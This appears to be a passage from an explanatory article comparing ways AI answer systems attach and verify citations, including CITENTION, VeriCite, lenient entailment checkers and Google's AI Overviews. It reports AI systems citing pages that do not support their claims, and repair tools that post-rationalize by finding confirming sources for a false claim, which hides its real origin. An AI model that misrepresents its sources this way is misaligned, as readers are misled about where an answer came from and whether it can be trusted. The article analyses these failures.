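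Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most. Their scores are weak evidence for that advice. A page that supports the claim counts as wrong if it isn't on the reference list, and a listed page counts as right even if the claim overstates its content. They also define coverage and recall in nearly the same way, yet CEG's recall on ALCE is 32% and its coverage is 75%. Oddly, the highest correctness on ALCE, 88%, came from a version that added citations without retrieving anything, and they don't explain why.

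The human evaluation is more relevant to whether sources support the claims. Two annotators checked 100 answers for each combination of method and dataset, and passed an answer only if its sources backed every claim. On average, 78% of answers passed when citations were added after the answer was written, and 69% passed when the model cited as it wrote. These averages include the versions without retrieval, so they are weak evidence about any particular system. Searching for citations afterwards seems to help, but more than a fifth of those answers still contained at least one unsupported claim.

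### Combining several signals

CITENTION, the method that Buchmann and Gurevych built after finding that language models and retrievers miss different documents, keeps the answer and recalculates its citations. It gives each document three kinds of score:

- how probable the model considered the citation when it wrote it
- how much attention the model paid to the document, which comes from the weights that a model's attention heads give to earlier text
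- how well the document matches the question and answer, according to BM25 and a dense retriever

The system adds these up, using weights it has learned from examples, and cites the documents with the highest totals.

Across six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, combining all the scores improved citations by at least 5% on average over the model's own. It helped every model on every dataset except Qwen3-32B on summaries of government reports. Attention did best at finding the document that states the answer, and the dense retriever did best at finding the earlier documents in a chain.

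The method takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any more text. In practice, the model must process the text again, since fast implementations of attention don't expose the attention weights. When a model reasons before it answers, the software must also ignore the reasoning text, which otherwise makes the attention scores worse.

CITENTION can replace a wrong citation or add a missing one, but it can't repair an unsupported claim. It could even make such a claim look better supported, because it always cites a fixed number of top-scoring documents, even when none of them supports the claim.

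### Verifying each claim

A system that checks every claim against its source can respond in three ways when the source does not support the claim. It can replace the source, which is the right repair for the telvarine sentence because a passage about patients over 70 exists. It can weaken the claim, for example by changing "older adults" to "adults aged 40 to 65". Or it can delete the claim, which is sensible if no source supports even a weaker version. Replacing the source is often enough, as *CiteFix* found in one commercial system.

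Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, chose deletion and added a search for more evidence:

1. The model writes a cited answer from five retrieved passages. An entailment model called TRUE checks each statement against its citations, and the system discards those that fail.
2. The model looks at each passage separately, decides whether it is useful, and if so answers the question from that passage alone. TRUE checks these statements too, and software labels the survivors with the passage's number.
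3. The model combines the surviving statements into one answer, removing repetition and merging citations.

With five passages, this takes 7 to 12 language model calls instead of one, plus a call to TRUE for every statement. The table compares VeriCite with ordinary prompting for cited answers, averaged over about 2,900 questions from four datasets.

| Model | Correctness: ordinary | Correctness: VeriCite | Citation F1: ordinary | Citation F1: VeriCite |
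| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 44.4 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.2 | 23.8 | 50.0 | 57.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.8 | 28.2 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 27.7 | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.6 | 30.6 | 47.2 | 57.6 |

Citations improved by 6–12 points, and average correctness barely changed. But on ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions, all five models' answers contained 12–17% fewer of the expected claims than with ordinary prompting. Explanations often go a little beyond any single passage, so a strict filter removes more of them.

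When Qian and colleagues removed the checks from the Llama version, its citation F1 on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 68.9, slightly below the 69.5 from ordinary prompting with one call. Drafting, extracting and rewriting therefore did not improve citations on this dataset without the checks. With the checks in place, the version that used only the draft answer scored 75.4, and the version that used only the evidence from separate passages scored 73.6.

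The final rewriting step seems to introduce some citation errors. Every statement that entered it had passed TRUE, but only 81% of the sentences in the final ASQA answers were fully supported. Merging two verified statements can produce a third that neither source supports, or lose a citation. Checking the finished text would catch some of these cases, but it would require another round of calls.

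The size of the improvement is also uncertain because ALCE uses TRUE to score citations, so a citation that wrongly passes the filter will also pass the scoring. This may be why TRUE (F1 of 80.1) did as well as DeepSeek-R1 (79.2), a far larger model, when Qian and colleagues tried both as the checker on 200 questions. Using Llama3-8B to check its own statements gave an F1 of 73.0.

### What a lenient checker lets through

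A checker's average accuracy can hide how well it handles citations that match the topic but do not support the claim. The checker in Shin and colleagues' cardiology study, for example, did very well mainly on mismatched identifiers, which are much easier to catch.

Suppose a system writes 1,000 citations, of which 800 support their claims, 100 are off topic, and 100 are on topic but don't support their claims. A checker then deletes every claim whose citation it rejects. The table uses the error rates that Verma measured for Claude Opus 4.6 on US court opinions. Random swaps stand in for the off-topic citations, and wrong page numbers stand in for the on-topic citations that don't support their claims.

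| | Before checking | After checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting | 800 | 767 |
| Off topic | 100 | 1 |
| On topic but unsupporting | 100 | 64 |
| Share without support | 20% | 8% |

The failure rate falls by more than half, but on-topic failures go from half of all errors to nearly all of those that remain. Readers who spot-check a few links will find that every source looks right, so they may understandably trust the rest too much. A stricter prompt would catch more of these failures, but in Verma's tests it also raised more false alarms, and each false alarm here deletes a good claim.

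If no source supports a claim, searching for a replacement until a lenient checker accepts one gives the checker a new chance to err with every page. TRUE accepted 32% of the unsupported claims from the 2023 search engine audit. If its errors on different pages were independent, it would have an 85% chance (1 − 0.68⁵) of accepting at least one of five unsupporting pages. The true figure should be lower, because the pages share a subject and the claim stays the same, so the errors are probably correlated. Still, a limit on the number of attempts, followed by deletion, seems safer than an open-ended search.

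### When a repair hides where the claim came from

Repairing a citation usually means finding a source that supports the claim, even if the model got the claim from somewhere else. This is deliberate post-rationalization, because the new citation is chosen for support without regard to faithfulness.

This is harmless if the claim is true and the reader only wants to confirm it, but a search for support for a false claim tends to find pages that repeat the mistake. In the earlier Bob Marley example, a repair tool looking for evidence for the wrong year, 1987, could quote it from the Wikipedia article that gave both years. The citation would then pass the "according to" test, but the answer would still be wrong and the reader would have lost an obvious reason to doubt it.

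Google's description of its AI answers in Search does not rule out citations that match the topic but fail to support the claim. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a page for website owners, covers how the company chooses links, how it checks that responses and links are accurate, and what to do about misattributed content. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes the main steps. Google's systems check that the ranked search results are relevant to the query and give snippets from them to the model, which may also run related searches. The model writes a response from what it found and then "cites and links to the pages that support the information", a step Google calls corroboration. The systems choose which supporting links to display based on relevance, quality, page layout and the diversity of sources.

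By that account, the links are meant to support the answer but need not be the pages it came from. The first check is for relevance to the query, so an on-topic page would pass even if it lacked the needed fact. Catching such a page then depends on the corroboration step and the later checks. Audits from earlier in 2026 found many claims in AI Overviews that the cited pages did not support.

Google can also decline to show an answer. An earlier Google document on AI Overviews describes "data voids", searches for which the web has little good information, and reports changes to make overviews appear less often for them. When a question has no good source, showing no overview avoids both a bad citation and a misleading repair.

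A developer who replaces sources could keep a record of the original and label the new link as added in a later check. Someone investigating a wrong answer could then see both the page the model first cited and the page that appeared to confirm the answer.
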